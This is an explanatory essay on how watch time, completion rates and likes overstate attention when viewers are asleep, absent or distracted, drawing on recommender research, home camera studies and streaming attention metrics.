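# What engagement signals measure when the audience is not paying attention

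## What engagement signals are and what inattention does to them

Engagement signals are records of user behaviour, such as minutes played, return visits or likes, that companies treat as evidence of interest or satisfaction. Streaming services and social networks use them to decide what to show next, and developers of AI chatbots use them to decide which kinds of answer a model should give more often. Companies value these signals for their quantity, since everyone who uses a product generates them, while few people stop to rate anything. But some of the signals come from people who are asleep, out of the room, busy with something else or clicking out of habit.

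Suppose a viewer falls asleep twenty minutes into the first episode of a series, and the streaming service automatically plays the next five. By morning, the log lists six completed episodes. The log is correct, because the television did play all six.

Some services limit how long autoplay runs without input from the viewer. On televisions, Netflix asks "Are you still watching?" after three episodes and 90 minutes of what its help page calls "uninterrupted watching", though nobody may have been watching. According to YouTube's *Autoplay videos* help page, autoplay on Wi-Fi stops only after four hours of inactivity, which is long enough for six forty-minute episodes.

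A default is what happens if the user does nothing. Automatic play is one example, and a subscription that renews each month is another. Even alert people can overlook defaults. In interviews that the University of Chicago reported, many Netflix users did not know that they could switch off the five-second countdown to the next episode.

### From the bedroom to the model

That viewer's state of mind leads to an action (or to none), the system logs an event, the event becomes a label, and a model is trained on the label. Hu, Koren and Volinsky showed each step in a 2008 television project, described in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*. They built a recommender system, software that predicts which items a person will like and suggests them, using data from about 300,000 set-top boxes. They distinguished explicit feedback, a judgement the user gives on purpose, such as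 a star rating, from implicit feedback, evidence about preferences that a system infers from behaviour without asking. They had only implicit feedback, and they conceded that when a set is tuned to a channel "the viewer might be asleep".

Each box recorded every change of channel with a time stamp. From these records Hu and colleagues computed r, the number of times a user had watched a programme in full, so that 0.7 means 70 per cent of one showing. Any r above zero produced a preference label p of 1, and a programme with no viewing got p = 0. The confidence, c = 1 + αr, set how much each label counted in training, and α = 40 worked well. The model gave every user and every programme a list of numbers, and training adjusted the lists until their products came close to the labels, with each error weighted by c. Six completed episodes give c = 241, so an error about the crime series counts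 241 times as much as an equal error about a programme the sleeper never opened.

Hu and colleagues recognized this problem and called it the momentum effect. It occurs when somebody leaves the television on and "does something else (or sleeps!)". They correct for it by giving less weight to each successive show after a channel change. The first show keeps 98 per cent of its weight, the second 88, the third 50, the fourth 12, the fifth 2 and the sixth almost nothing. Six episodes in a row then count as about 2.5, which lowers c from 241 to about 101, but the label p stays at 1. In the variant they ran on the television data, where confidence grows with the logarithm of r, the same correction would lower c by only about 4 per cent.

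No step in this chain observes attention. It is assumed, usually in the wording used when an event is turned into a label. Gulevskaia, Trapeznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction*, define watch time as the time a user "spends viewing" a video, in feeds where videos start automatically. Their model separates quick skips, which they interpret as lack of interest, from longer plays, which they describe as "active engagement (actual viewing)". A clip playing on an unattended phone would be counted among the longer plays. In the data behind *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025), some plays lasted longer than the video itself. The paper attributes this to users who "occasionally linger", which may be right, but a clip that loops with nobody watching can produce the same record.

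*Beyond the past* (2025) takes a more cautious approach. It starts with nearly 900 million listening events from the music service Deezer and keeps only tracks that users picked themselves, because algorithmic suggestions may meet with more passive engagement. This is a sensible way to filter for active choice, but it doesn't show whether the listener was still listening when the track ended.

### What the companies are trying to measure

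A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters, which here is value, the benefit a person gets, judged by their own purposes. In its *Q2 26 Shareholder Letter* (2026), Netflix wrote that it had used "engagement" as shorthand for the value it delivers, and that it now knows "not all hours are equal". It still calculates views as hours viewed divided by runtime, so if the crime series has six episodes, the sleeper has added one full view. Netflix's *What We Watched the Second Half of 2024* defended this measure on the grounds that views correlate highly with completion, but a series can play to the end while the viewer is asleep. Netflix's *What We Watched the First Half of 2026* (2026), which puts viewing at more than 97 billion hours, describes engagement as people deciding to press play and then "stay to watch". The sleeper decided to press play but made no later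 decision to stay.

*Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix* (Pan, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes a richer proxy, a score for each recommendation that can combine whether the member played the title, finished it and gave it a thumbs-up. Netflix trains its recommender to raise that score. Many members never rate what they watch, so a second model predicts the missing rating from other data, such as early play patterns. If six episodes played in a row with nobody watching, the predicted rating would presumably rise, and the recommender would then be trained on an opinion the member never gave.

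Before a change reaches everyone, companies usually run an A/B test, in which they give randomly chosen users different versions of a product and compare their behaviour. Netflix judged its tests by medium-term engagement and by retention, meaning whether members keep subscribing, as Gomez-Uribe and Hunt explained in *The Netflix Recommender System* (2015). Gulevskaia and colleagues tested their model on live users for a month and a half and measured a 9.26 per cent rise in session depth, one of their engagement metrics. Random assignment puts about as many sleeping viewers in each group, which keeps the comparison fair unless the change affects how much plays unattended, as a shorter countdown to the next episode would.

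Chatbot developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare a model's answers and a reward model learns from those judgements to score new answers. Further training then moves the chatbot towards answers that score highly. If a user gives a thumbs-up to a long reply after reading only its first line, the reward model gets another example of a long reply that earned approval.

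Whether a platform asked for a signal doesn't show how much thought the user put into it, since a user may skip a video deliberately or give a thumbs-up by reflex. For *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 34 users of social platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin. Some deliberately skipped videos they would normally enjoy, hoping that the algorithm would offer something different. Li and colleagues call this intentional implicit feedback.

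### Five states of inattention

An inattentive audience is made up of people who are asleep, absent, distracted, using something as background, or responding by habit when a platform records a signal from them. These states affect the recorded signals in different ways. Camera studies of viewing have tried to count some of these people.

| State | Watch time | Retention | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
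| Absent: out of the room | Grows until the person returns or playback stops | Adds to recorded use; the subscription renews regardless | Normally none |
| Asleep | Grows for hours, mostly at night; can yield whole completed series | As for absence, with more recorded use per night | None, though a model may predict some |
| Distracted by something else | Counts in full for a programme half followed | The visit is real, the interest uncertain | Occasional, on partial knowledge |
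| Deliberate background use | Very long totals | Often strong, and often for good reason | Can reflect usefulness for a task more than love of the content |
| Habitual clicking | Starts more plays and dismisses prompts that would have stopped them | Frequent visits by routine; renewals without a decision | Inflated by likes and confirmations given unread |

Background use is hard to interpret because people can value something they barely pay attention to. *Modeling Activity-Driven Music Listening with PACE* (2024) gives the example of a student who plays lo-fi music to concentrate and chooses different music for leisure or for time with friends. The student hardly listens to the lo-fi but gets what they wanted from it. A platform that discarded those hours would miss that the music was useful, but it would also be wrong to conclude from them that the student wants lo-fi when out with friends.

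Habitual clicking is unusual in that the person is awake and does something. Engagement signals are especially hard to interpret when doing nothing also counts as an answer. *Bsmooth* (2016), on software that works out which meaning of an ambiguous search term a user intends, points out that when someone accepts the default choice, the log doesn't show whether the reason was satisfaction, indifference or "laziness". Its experiments were fairly reassuring. With both a good default and a bad one, workers selected the various options at similar rates whether the feedback was explicit or implicit. But these workers had a task to do, and it would be rash to expect the same of somebody dozing through an autoplay countdown.

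### Noise, bias and a true record of something else

Suppose people attend to a show for 20 minutes on average, and the logging clock records each viewer's time with an error of a couple of minutes, as often too long as too short. If these errors are random noise, they mostly cancel over 10,000 viewers, so the average is right to within a second or two, and more data would bring it closer.

Now suppose the clock is perfect, but one viewer in ten falls asleep and adds 100 minutes of playback. The average rises by ten minutes to 30, however many viewers there are, so it systematically overestimates attention. If every show gained the same ten minutes, their ranking would not change. But people fall asleep more often during shows they play in bed than during shows they play at breakfast, so bedtime shows move up the ranking.

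An engineer who plans network capacity can use the same log and find no error in it. She needs hours of playback, and a television uses the same data whether its viewer is awake or asleep. Her colleague in recommendations has an equally accurate record of playback, but he takes it to measure attention. He can subtract the average excess of playback over attention if someone has estimated it, but that estimate has to come from outside the log, because cleaning the log can't add information about attention.

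Research on recommenders tends to treat all of this as noise. In *Denoising Implicit Feedback for Recommendation*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2020) define a false-positive interaction as one where the logged label is 1 but the user's true preference is 0. They trained the same recommender with and without these interactions and measured the share of items users really liked that appeared among its top twenty suggestions. Including the false positives cut that share by about 24 per cent on a set of news clicks and by nearly 10 per cent on Amazon book purchases. In the news data, however, they identified false positives as visits of under ten seconds, a rule that would count a sleeper's eight-hour session as genuine. They also assume that false positives are a minority, and regard data that break this assumption as unsuitable for training.

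In reinforcement learning, a program learns to maximize a number, the reward, which it receives when it does well. Most methods tolerate a noisy reward. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies the harder case in which the observed reward is a biased estimate of the true one. The observed reward in a situation s is written R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s)), where Ṙ is the true reward and C_s is a corruption that can differ from one situation to the next. By extension, a feedback channel from user to learning system is corrupted when the signal that arrives differs systematically from the value it is meant to measure, as it does at bedtime.

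They also proved that if the corruption can take any form, then for every true reward there is an opposite one, with a matching corruption, that produces exactly the same observations. For example, a gripping series watched by an alert audience can produce the same logs as a dull one that plays while its audience sleeps. A learner needs more information, or an assumption about where the corruption lies, to tell them apart.

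### Compulsion

A long session can leave a user unsatisfied even when they are paying close attention. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who refills an empty bowl of potato chips when the guest was hoping the host would take it away. The paper's model splits a user into an impulsive self and a reflective one. After each item, the impulsive self goes straight on to the next with probability p. Otherwise the reflective self decides, and it still wants more with probability q.

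The reflective self alone would consume 1/(1 − q) items on average, which is five if q is 0.8. After it wants to stop, the impulsive self adds an average of p/(1 − p) more, which is nine if p is 0.9. The log then contains fourteen items, of which the user wanted five. A platform that treats session length as a measure of enjoyment will look for content that raises p as readily as content that raises q.

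A compulsive scroller watches the screen throughout, notices each clip, wants it, and later wishes they had gone to bed. Camera footage would show that a sleeper isn't watching, but it would make the scroller look like a keen viewer. A prompt that asks whether anyone is still watching stops playback for the sleeper, while the scroller presses "yes" and continues. Compulsion and inattention are sometimes hard to separate. Kleinberg and colleagues mention that people can choose "mindlessly" as well as short-sightedly, and someone who reaches for the next clip without noticing belongs with the habitual clickers.

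## How often people are not watching what is playing

American researchers hid cameras in people's television sets and recorded 95 homes for 6,000 hours while the sets were on. For 19 per cent of that time nobody was watching. People within range of the lens spent 25 per cent of their time there on "non-viewing activities", which included fighting and making love. Robert Silvey, the BBC's head of audience research, described the study in a London lecture in January 1966, which the New Zealand newspaper The Press reported in *What The Secret TV Cameras Saw* (1966).

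The two percentages cannot be added together, because the 19 per cent is a share of the hours a set was on and the 25 per cent is a share of the time people spent in front of a set. Later researchers have mostly measured one or the other.

### Nobody in the room

Twenty years later, Anderson, Lorch and colleagues placed time-lapse video equipment in the homes of 99 families with young children (460 people) for ten days at a time (*Television viewing at home*, 1986). In 4,672 hours of recordings, the room contained no viewers for 14.7 per cent of the time the television was on. This is close to Silvey's figure but slightly lower, perhaps because "nobody watching" can include people who are in the room and ignoring the set. Together, the two figures suggest that about one hour in six of American television played to nobody. Sets of that period kept playing until somebody switched them off or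 the station closed for the night, somewhat like autoplay without the "Are you still watching?" prompt.

More recently, *How Viewer Tuning, Presence and Attention Respond to Ad Content* (McGranaghan, Liaukonyte and Wilbur, 2021) measured something else and concluded that 30 per cent of television advertisements "play to empty rooms". Its data came from TVision, an American company that installs cameras and microphones on the main television of households that agree to it. Between July 2016 and June 2017, TVision's software observed 3,659 viewers in 1,155 households, checking five or six times a second who was in the room and whether their eyes were open and on the screen.

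That phrase is looser than their definition, which applies to each viewer separately. A person has an opportunity to see an ad if their set shows it for at least two seconds and they were in the room for at least two seconds of the first ad in that commercial break. They miss a later ad if they are in the room for less than two seconds of it. Somebody who goes to make tea while their partner stays on the sofa therefore adds to the 30 per cent, although the room isn't empty. A television left on all afternoon in an empty flat adds nothing, because nobody is there when the breaks begin. The 30 per cent is an estimate of how often people who were there at the start of a break miss an ad by leaving, and it can't be applied to all playback.

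In the same data, the average viewer's television stayed tuned for 96.3 per cent of the ad seconds, but the viewer was in the room for only 54.6 per cent of them. Viewers were about four times as likely to leave the room as to change the channel. The set-top boxes in Hu, Koren and Volinsky's television project recorded channel changes, so they would have missed most of these exits.

Liaukonyte told AdExchanger, for *TV's Viewability Problem*, that advertisers often budget a fixed allowance for absent viewers. But absence varies by ad and audience. Ads for prescription drugs drove more people out of the room than other ads did, especially when the drug treated a common or severe illness. Older women were present for 67.3 per cent of ad seconds on average, compared with 50.6 per cent for younger men.

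### In the room and looking elsewhere

Bechtel, Achelpohl and Akers filmed 20 families in Kansas City for a US Surgeon General's inquiry that began in 1969. They reported the results in *Television and Social Behavior*, edited by Rubinstein, Comstock and Murray. One camera faced the family and another faced the screen. Every two and a half minutes of tape, coders placed each person on a six-level scale, from responding actively to the programme down to being out of the room. The top three levels, which included eating or knitting while keeping an eye on the screen, counted as watching.

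By this measure, people watched films for 76 per cent of the time that films were on. The share was 71.4 per cent for children's programmes, 58.7 for sport, 55.2 for news and 54.8 for commercials. Time out of the room counts as not watching, so these figures are lower than they would be if they covered only the time people were in the room.

Anderson and colleagues measured the share of their time with television that people spent looking at it. This share rose steeply through the preschool years, levelled off at about 70 per cent among schoolchildren and fell again in adulthood. In these homes, it was not significantly correlated with how long people spent with the television, which is a problem for anyone who treats watch time as a sign of interest.

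Phones and laptops have since given people more to look at. Google and the eye-tracking company Tobii Pro sent 34 people in Sweden glasses that photographed their eyes up to 100 times a second and filmed what was in front of them. The participants wore the glasses for a week while using media at home. The recordings covered 775 hours of media exposure, including 537 hours of television. Participants' eyes were off the television for a third of the television time. They were looking at another device for just over a quarter of it, and were ironing, minding children or doing something else offline for just under a tenth. One father had the television on while he watched a different show on his laptop and his son watched YouTube on a tablet.

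These participants looked at the television about as much as Anderson's schoolchildren had thirty-odd years earlier. That similarity doesn't establish that phones have changed nothing, because most of the Swedes were under 30 and the researchers chose them partly for being at ease with media technology. The results also can't show how often a television is on in an empty room, since people put the glasses on in order to use media.

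Surveys produce much higher numbers for second screens. According to EMARKETER's *TV’s attention gap makes smarter frequency and creative variety essential*, the research company Attest found in 2026 that 88 per cent of US adults do other things while watching television and 68 per cent use a second screen. These figures count everyone who ever does so, and the 68 per cent includes both people who check one message during a film and people who scroll throughout it. The survey is therefore compatible with the Swedish finding that other devices took about a quarter of the time.

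Even direct measurements of attention to advertisements differ widely. In the Swedish study, people looked at television ads for about half the time the ads were on. McGranaghan and colleagues found that the average viewer had eyes on the screen for 7.7 per cent of ad seconds, or 11.7 per cent excluding ads missed because the viewer was out of the room. A fourfold difference is probably too large to come from national habits alone. The Swedish glasses tracked the eye from a few centimetres away, while TVision used a camera by the television to infer where people were looking from the position and angle of their faces. Researchers could use either instrument to compare one ad with another, but the true level of attention remains quite uncertain.

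### Differences between services and times of day

TVision now has an opt-in panel of 5,000 American homes, which it weights to represent the country. TVision's *State of Streaming* (2026) compares YouTube on television sets with seven large services, including Netflix, Disney+ and Amazon Prime Video, in the second half of 2025. It uses the attention-to-duration ratio, which is roughly the share of a viewing session that people spend looking at the screen.

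| Time of day | Seven large services | YouTube |
|---|---|---|
| Early morning | 16.4% | 13.6% |
| Daytime | 21.7% | 15.9% |
| Prime time | 26.2% | 17.6% |
| Late evening, after the late news | 25.2% | 16.4% |
| Overnight | 19.6% | 15.2% |

Attention on the large services falls by about a fifth between late evening and the overnight hours, as one would expect if some viewers had fallen asleep. But it is even lower in the early morning, when people are more likely to be dressing or making breakfast than going to sleep. We therefore can't tell from a low ratio at a given hour why people aren't paying attention.

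The size of YouTube's deficit depends on the comparison. In prime time the seven services score 49 per cent higher than YouTube. The Video Advertising Bureau (VAB), an American trade body, commissioned its own analysis from TVision covering July 2024 to June 2025. In VAB's *The Impression Gap*, 21 "premium" services, a broader group that includes free channels with advertising and live television bundles, average only 18 per cent higher than YouTube on the same ratio. YouTube came 14th of 19 entries in the ranking, ahead of several services that VAB classes as premium. The share of a session that viewers spent in the room was only 5 per cent higher for the premium services, so most of the difference came from where people looked while they were there.

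Age matters more than the choice of service. On an index where 100 is the norm, viewers aged 55 and over scored 138 on the premium services and 122.5 on YouTube, while children and teenagers scored 62.9 on the premium services and 55.4 on YouTube. Within each age group, the premium services led YouTube by 8 to 14 per cent, compared with 18 per cent overall, which suggests that part of YouTube's deficit comes from its younger audience.

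Anderson and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with schoolchildren looking at the screen more than adults did. Tablets may explain some of the low scores for the young. VAB's definition may also contribute, because it counts only stretches of at least 30 seconds of consistent viewing. If a child kept glancing away, it would leave out viewing time that a human coder would have counted.

### Asleep in front of the screen

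None of these studies gives a figure for the hours that play to sleeping viewers, and there seems to be no good measured estimate anywhere. The available evidence is people's own reports of their habits. In a survey for the television manufacturer LG, described in Sleep Review, 61 per cent of Americans said they fall asleep with the television on. The National Sleep Research Resource, a data archive, holds answers from 735 participants in the Cleveland Family Study, a research project on sleep disorders, about how often they fall asleep while watching television. Of these participants, 37 per cent answered "frequently" (142 people) or "always or almost always" (129), while 104 people answered "never". Participants in sleep research may well doze off more than other people, so the 37 per cent shouldn't be read as a national rate.

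A lot of viewing happens before bed. Basner and Dinges analysed answers from 21,475 people in the American Time Use Survey between 2003 and 2006 and found that television took up almost half of the time before bed, according to the American Academy of Sleep Medicine's *Television watching before bedtime can lead to sleep debt*. Some people watch while trying to fall asleep. In the academy's *AASM Sleep Prioritization Survey* (2023), half of 2,005 US adults said they watch television when they have trouble sleeping, and 45 per cent said they use a smartphone.

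Converting such answers into hours requires knowing how long playback continues after people fall asleep. Suppose that 37 per cent of people fall asleep in front of the television every other night. This adds about 6 minutes of unattended playback per person per day if a sleep timer stops it after half an hour, and about 33 minutes if it runs for three hours. The surveys are consistent with either figure. A panel like TVision's could probably narrow the range, since its software checks whether people's eyes are open, but the published categories count a sleeper on the sofa as present and inattentive, the same as somebody reading a book.

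Attention is even harder to measure for music and podcasts than for video, because a camera can't tell whether a person wearing headphones is listening. As with video, there seems to be no measured estimate of how much plays while people are asleep or absent.

### What "eyes on screen" misses

The people who built these measures know that looking at a screen is different from paying attention to it. McGranaghan and colleagues point out that a viewer may follow an ad by ear while looking away, or stare at the screen while thinking about something else. A camera would record a cook who is following a football match from the commentary as inattentive, and a person who gazes at the news while worrying about work as attentive.

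These errors probably affect some programmes more than others. Viewers have to watch the screen to follow a subtitled drama, but they miss little of a talk show or concert if they look away, so a ranking by gaze will favour the drama. This may explain some of YouTube's low score, as it carries a lot of music and talk.

Researchers at the University of Leeds filmed 17 British families with sound for two three-week periods, and Sheila Byfield of the media agency MindShare described the results in Strategy's *What people really do during commercials*. In some homes the television was rarely off, and its sound was a background to whatever else people were doing. Byfield thought these homes were using television more like radio. People in them may still have valued it, as the student with the lo-fi playlist did.

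Even so, gaze data contain information that playback data lack. McGranaghan and colleagues studied all 180 national ads from two American football playoff games on one day in January 2017, comparing Google searches for each brand in the two minutes from the ad's appearance with those in the two minutes before. The amount of tuned viewing among everyone who had an opportunity to see an ad did not reliably predict the rise in searches. Presence and attention did, and attention remained a significant predictor after the researchers controlled for differences between quarter-hours of the games. Two games are a small sample, and searching for a brand is very different from enjoying a programme, but the result is some evidence that an eyes-on-screen measure captures more than which way people are facing.

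### Which figures can be compared

In August 2026 TVision announced that people spend more than 200 minutes a day with video, that 24 of those minutes are opportunities to see advertising, and that viewers are attentive for nine of the 24, or 37.5 per cent. But in a study by McGranaghan and colleagues that used TVision's equipment, regular viewers paid attention to 1.1 of 8.9 ad minutes, or about 12 per cent. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, noted that TVision gave no period or sample for the figures it announced and did not disclose whether they came from its own panel.

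Different definitions can produce gaps this large even when viewers behave the same way. TVision's *State of Streaming* counts an ad impression as attentive if the viewer looks at the screen for at least two seconds. A two-second glance at a thirty-second ad therefore counts in full, while a measure based on the share of seconds watched would score it at about 7 per cent. Two industry bodies, the Media Rating Council and the Interactive Advertising Bureau, published minimum requirements for attention measurement in November 2025, but PPC Land observed that these don't make different vendors' numbers interchangeable.

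The empty-room figures from the 1960s and 1980s can be compared because both are shares of the time that sets were on. The looking times from Anderson's families and the Swedish volunteers can be compared only roughly because the people and equipment were so different. TVision's figures for services and times of day can be compared with one another as long as the ratio, the period and the list of services stay the same. Survey percentages of people who fall asleep or pick up a phone should be kept separate, since they can't be converted into a share of viewing without knowing how often people do these things and for how long.

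### Who agrees to be filmed, and who pays

In Kansas City, 75 per cent of the people asked to have a camera on their television refused, so Bechtel and his colleagues had to fill 12 of their 20 places with volunteers, usually acquaintances or employees of the foundation that ran the study. The volunteers reported watching 6.2 hours of television a day, twice the 3.1 hours reported by the people who refused. TVision can weight its panel by traits such as age, but this can't correct for other differences between households that accept a camera and those that don't.

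Being filmed also changes behaviour. Half of the Kansas City families thought the camera had influenced them. One participant "felt a little guilty about not watching", and another said they had turned the set on more. If guilt was common, the films overstate attention. Written diaries overstate it too. Bechtel and colleagues' families watched for about three hours for every four they wrote down.

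Much of the recent evidence comes from companies with a commercial interest in the findings. TVision sells attention data to advertisers and media companies, who have more reason to buy it if ordinary audience figures look inadequate. Viant, which makes software for buying advertising, has owned TVision since May 2026, and PPC Land has asked whether TVision's panel can stay independent. McGranaghan and his co-authors reported no funding or conflicts of interest, although TVision supplied their data.

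Google, which owns YouTube, reported from the Swedish study that YouTube ads held people's gaze for two thirds of the time they were on, compared with half for television ads. VAB, whose members include premium television providers according to its press release *For Marketers, Premium Video Outperforms YouTube*, found that YouTube held people's gaze less well than premium television did. Each organization published a comparison that favored its own side, but both results could be true because they measured different things. Google compared ads and included YouTube on phones, where YouTube's figure was highest, while VAB compared whole viewing sessions on television sets.

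## Watch time: how unattended playback becomes a sign of interest

Camera panels cover a few thousand homes, far too few to label every play on a large streaming service, so recommenders learn from the player's timer instead. For each play, the log records the user, the video, the video's length d and how long it played, w. A rule then converts w into a training label.

*Formulating Video Watch Success Signals for Recommendations on Short Video Platforms* (Saket, Velugoti and Mehrotra, 2023) compares several rules for counting a play as a success, using an app with 200 million users. One rule requires a play to last more than 20 seconds, and another requires it to cover more than half of the video. A third uses the play's percentile among plays of videos of the same length. The 20-second rule favours long videos, because a 15-second clip can't pass it in one play, while the half-length rule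 favours short ones. These rules use only watch time and video length, so the label doesn't depend on whether the user touched the controls while the video played.

This matters more when videos start automatically. With autoplay on, a Netflix viewer has to act to stop watching but not to start the next episode. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) note in *SWAT* that short-video apps typically replay a clip when it ends. Somebody who falls asleep over a feed may therefore add one very long play instead of a string of completed ones. According to Gulevskaia and colleagues, some platforms log the repeats and others cap watch time at the video's length. With a cap, the sleeper's play looks like any other complete view.

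### Watch time as YouTube's target

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) described a system that ranked videos largely by watch time. The system's objective was "generally a simple function of expected watch time per impression" (quoted in Tubefilter's *Reverse Engineering The YouTube Algorithm*, 2017). An impression is one showing of a video's thumbnail to one user.

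The model predicted watch time per impression using weighted logistic regression. It learned to separate clicked impressions from unclicked ones, but each clicked impression counted in proportion to the time the user then spent on the video. Suppose YouTube shows a thumbnail 1,000 times, and 20 people click and watch for ten minutes each. The clicked impressions have a total weight of 200 and the unclicked ones 980, so the model learns odds of 200/980, or about 0.204. This is close to the actual average of 0.2 minutes per impression (200 minutes over 1,000 impressions). If one of the 20 falls asleep and the video runs for another three hours, the odds almost double, to 0.39.

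The approximation works because few people click. Autoplay removes the click, the only action in the data that showed a viewer choosing a video. When every video in a feed plays automatically, there are no unclicked impressions, so the denominator is zero. Yang and colleagues give the zero denominator as a reason short-video platforms need other methods.

A YouTube spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that the company changed its recommendations in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", using surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. But YouTube's help pages still list two measures of watch time (average view duration and average percentage viewed) among the signals that inform ranking.

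### Interest, length and hesitation

Recommender researchers know that minutes are a poor measure of interest, and they have developed a series of corrections. One of the clearest comes from Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering User Interest from Biased and Noised Watch Time in Video Recommendation*. They write the expected watch time of a user on a video as

w = p·w⁺ + (1 − p)·w⁻

where p is the probability that the user is interested, w⁺ is the mean watch time for interested users and w⁻ is the mean for uninterested ones. Both means depend on the video's length. If interested people watch a one-minute clip for 40 seconds on average and uninterested people for 10, a user with an even chance of being interested has an expected watch time of 25 seconds.

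Duration bias arises because w⁺ grows with video length. Someone who loves a 20-second clip can watch only 20 seconds of it, while someone who mildly likes a four-minute video may watch for a minute. A recommender that uses watch time as a measure of interest will therefore favour longer videos.

Zhao and colleagues call the other problem noisy watching, which makes w⁻ greater than zero. It comes from viewers who are awake but need time to find out that they dislike something, especially if the opening is misleading or they trust the recommender.

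To check that duration bias and noisy watching both exist, Zhao and colleagues used records from the Chinese video app Kuaishou. They assumed that a user was interested in a video if they liked, forwarded or commented on it, followed its creator or opened the creator's profile. Mean watch time for these videos rose with length. Users had also spent time on videos they marked with a "hate" button, and more on the longer ones. This is reasonable evidence for both effects, but everyone in these two groups had pressed a button, so the data probably include few people who slept through a whole video.

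An obvious remedy is to divide watch time by video length. Zhao and colleagues show that the resulting completion rate ranks videos by interest only if w⁺ and w⁻ are both proportional to length, which they are not in the Kuaishou data. Two more refined methods compare each play with plays of videos of similar length, using either its distance from the average or its rank. Both work only if the distribution of interest is much the same at every length, which would not be true if, for example, the platform's long videos were better than its short ones.

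Their own correction, D²Co, estimates w⁺ and w⁻ separately for each length. At any given length, watch times in the Kuaishou data form two humps, one from people who left early and the other from people who stayed. D²Co fits a bell curve to each hump, takes the two means as w⁻ and w⁺, and smooths them across neighbouring lengths. Rearranging the equation then gives the interest label:

p = (w − w⁻) / (w⁺ − w⁻)

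In the one-minute example, a play of 25 seconds gets a label of 0.5 and a play of 40 seconds gets 1. A second version replaces the straight line with an exponential curve, which makes the label less sensitive to errors in the estimated means.

On the Kuaishou data, one standard recommender trained on raw watch time scored 0.584 at ranking interesting videos above uninteresting ones for the same user, where guessing scores 0.5. The second version of the correction raised the score to 0.653. A model trained directly on the test's definition of interest scored 0.664, so the correction closed most of the gap between that model and the one trained on raw watch time.

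But that definition also came from watch time. A user counted as interested if they finished a video of up to 18 seconds or played a longer one for more than 18 seconds. Anyone who fell asleep during a video would usually have counted as interested, so the test couldn't show whether the correction mishandles sleeping users.

Zhao and colleagues define "valid views" in much the same way. In their seven-day A/B test in the video feed of Huawei's browser, valid views rose by 8.35 per cent and mean watch time by 1.31 per cent, though the daily change in watch time ranged from a fall of 4 per cent to a rise of 7.4 per cent. The method evidently found videos that people played for longer than a few seconds. It is harder to tell from these figures whether viewers were more satisfied.

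### A term for the sleeper

A full play by a sleeping viewer falls in the upper hump, with the plays of people who stayed because they were interested. As an illustration that goes beyond Zhao and colleagues' model, suppose that a share s of plays run unattended, for u minutes on average. Expected watch time becomes

w = (1 − s)·[p·w⁺ + (1 − p)·w⁻] + s·u

The log contains w, but s and u cannot be determined from it. Zhao and colleagues limit their labels to between 0 and 1, so a video that plays to the end while the viewer sleeps will generally get a label of 1. Suppose a fifth of awake viewers are interested, and one play in ten is unattended and gets a label of 1. Even if the labels for awake viewers are right on average, the overall average is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.28, which is 40 per cent higher than the true level of interest among awake viewers.

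The error can be much larger for long videos. For example, a recommender might compare a 30-minute documentary that people watch for 18 minutes on average with a three-hour narration in a soothing voice. Of the people who start the narration, 92 per cent leave after five minutes, and 8 per cent fall asleep and let it finish. No one is interested in it, so p = 0, but its mean watch time is 0.92 × 5 + 0.08 × 180 = 19 minutes. A recommender that ranks by mean watch time will therefore put the narration above the documentary. The sleepers account for 14.4 of the 19 minutes, and the median viewer leaves after five. The narration ranks higher if more than about 7.4 per cent of its audience falls asleep.

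Dividing watch time by length fixes the problem in this case. The documentary's completion rate is 60 per cent and the narration's is 10.6 per cent. But suppose the uploader cuts the narration into 18 ten-minute chapters and autoplay runs them in order, which YouTube's four-hour limit would allow. For every 100 people who start, 92 still leave halfway through the first chapter, but the other eight complete all 18, adding 144 complete plays to the log.

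| Measure | Documentary | Narration as one video | Narration in 18 chapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per person who starts | 18 | 19 | 19 |
| Minutes per play | 18 | 19 | 8.1 |
| Average completion per play | 60% | 10.6% | 80.5% |

The first chapter has a completion rate of 54 per cent, which is lower than the documentary's. Each later chapter has a completion rate of 100 per cent, because the only people left are asleep. The audience behaved the same way in both versions of the narration, but the completion rate rose from far below the documentary's to well above it. An uploader could exploit this by making content for sleeping viewers.

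Ranking by the median would place both versions low, since the median viewer of each leaves after five minutes. But the median doesn't reflect how long the remaining viewers stay. A three-hour lecture that bores 92 per cent of viewers and fascinates the other 8 per cent could have the same watch times as the narration, and a good recommender would find more people like that 8 per cent. The time since the viewer last pressed anything might help distinguish the lecture from the narration.

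### Could newer methods detect a sleeping viewer?

*Counteracting Duration Bias in Video Recommendation via Counterfactual Watch Time* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) addresses a weakness in the earlier corrections, which treat every completed play as a sign of equally high interest. In data from Kuaishou and the Chinese app WeChat, completed plays of longer videos were more likely to come with a like or a forward than those of short ones. The paper therefore tries to estimate how long a person would have watched if the video had been long enough. This counterfactual watch time equals the time they actually watched if they left early, and is at least that long if they finished.

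An economic model links watch time to interest. In the model, the enjoyment from each additional second falls as the video goes on, while the cost per second, which includes time, mental energy and attention, stays constant. A rational viewer stops when the two are equal. If the initial enjoyment is ω and the cost per second is c, the counterfactual watch time is ω/c − 1 seconds. With ω = 31 and c = 1, the viewer stops after 30 seconds.

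This model fails when the viewer falls asleep. A sleeper uses no attention, so the effort of continuing, c, drops towards zero. If c falls to 0.1 and interest stays the same, the formula gives a watch time of 309 seconds. But the method uses a single value of c, set in advance, so it would attribute the longer play to ten times the initial enjoyment. The problem is worse for completed plays, because training treats them only as a lower limit on interest and never penalises a higher estimate.

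Apart from the problem of sleeping viewers, the method does well. It predicted watch time more accurately than earlier methods in nearly every comparison, and it raised mean watch time by 2.9 per cent in a week-long A/B test. Its largest gains over the earlier methods were on the WeChat data, where 45.5 per cent of plays were complete, compared with 17.5 per cent in the Kuaishou data.

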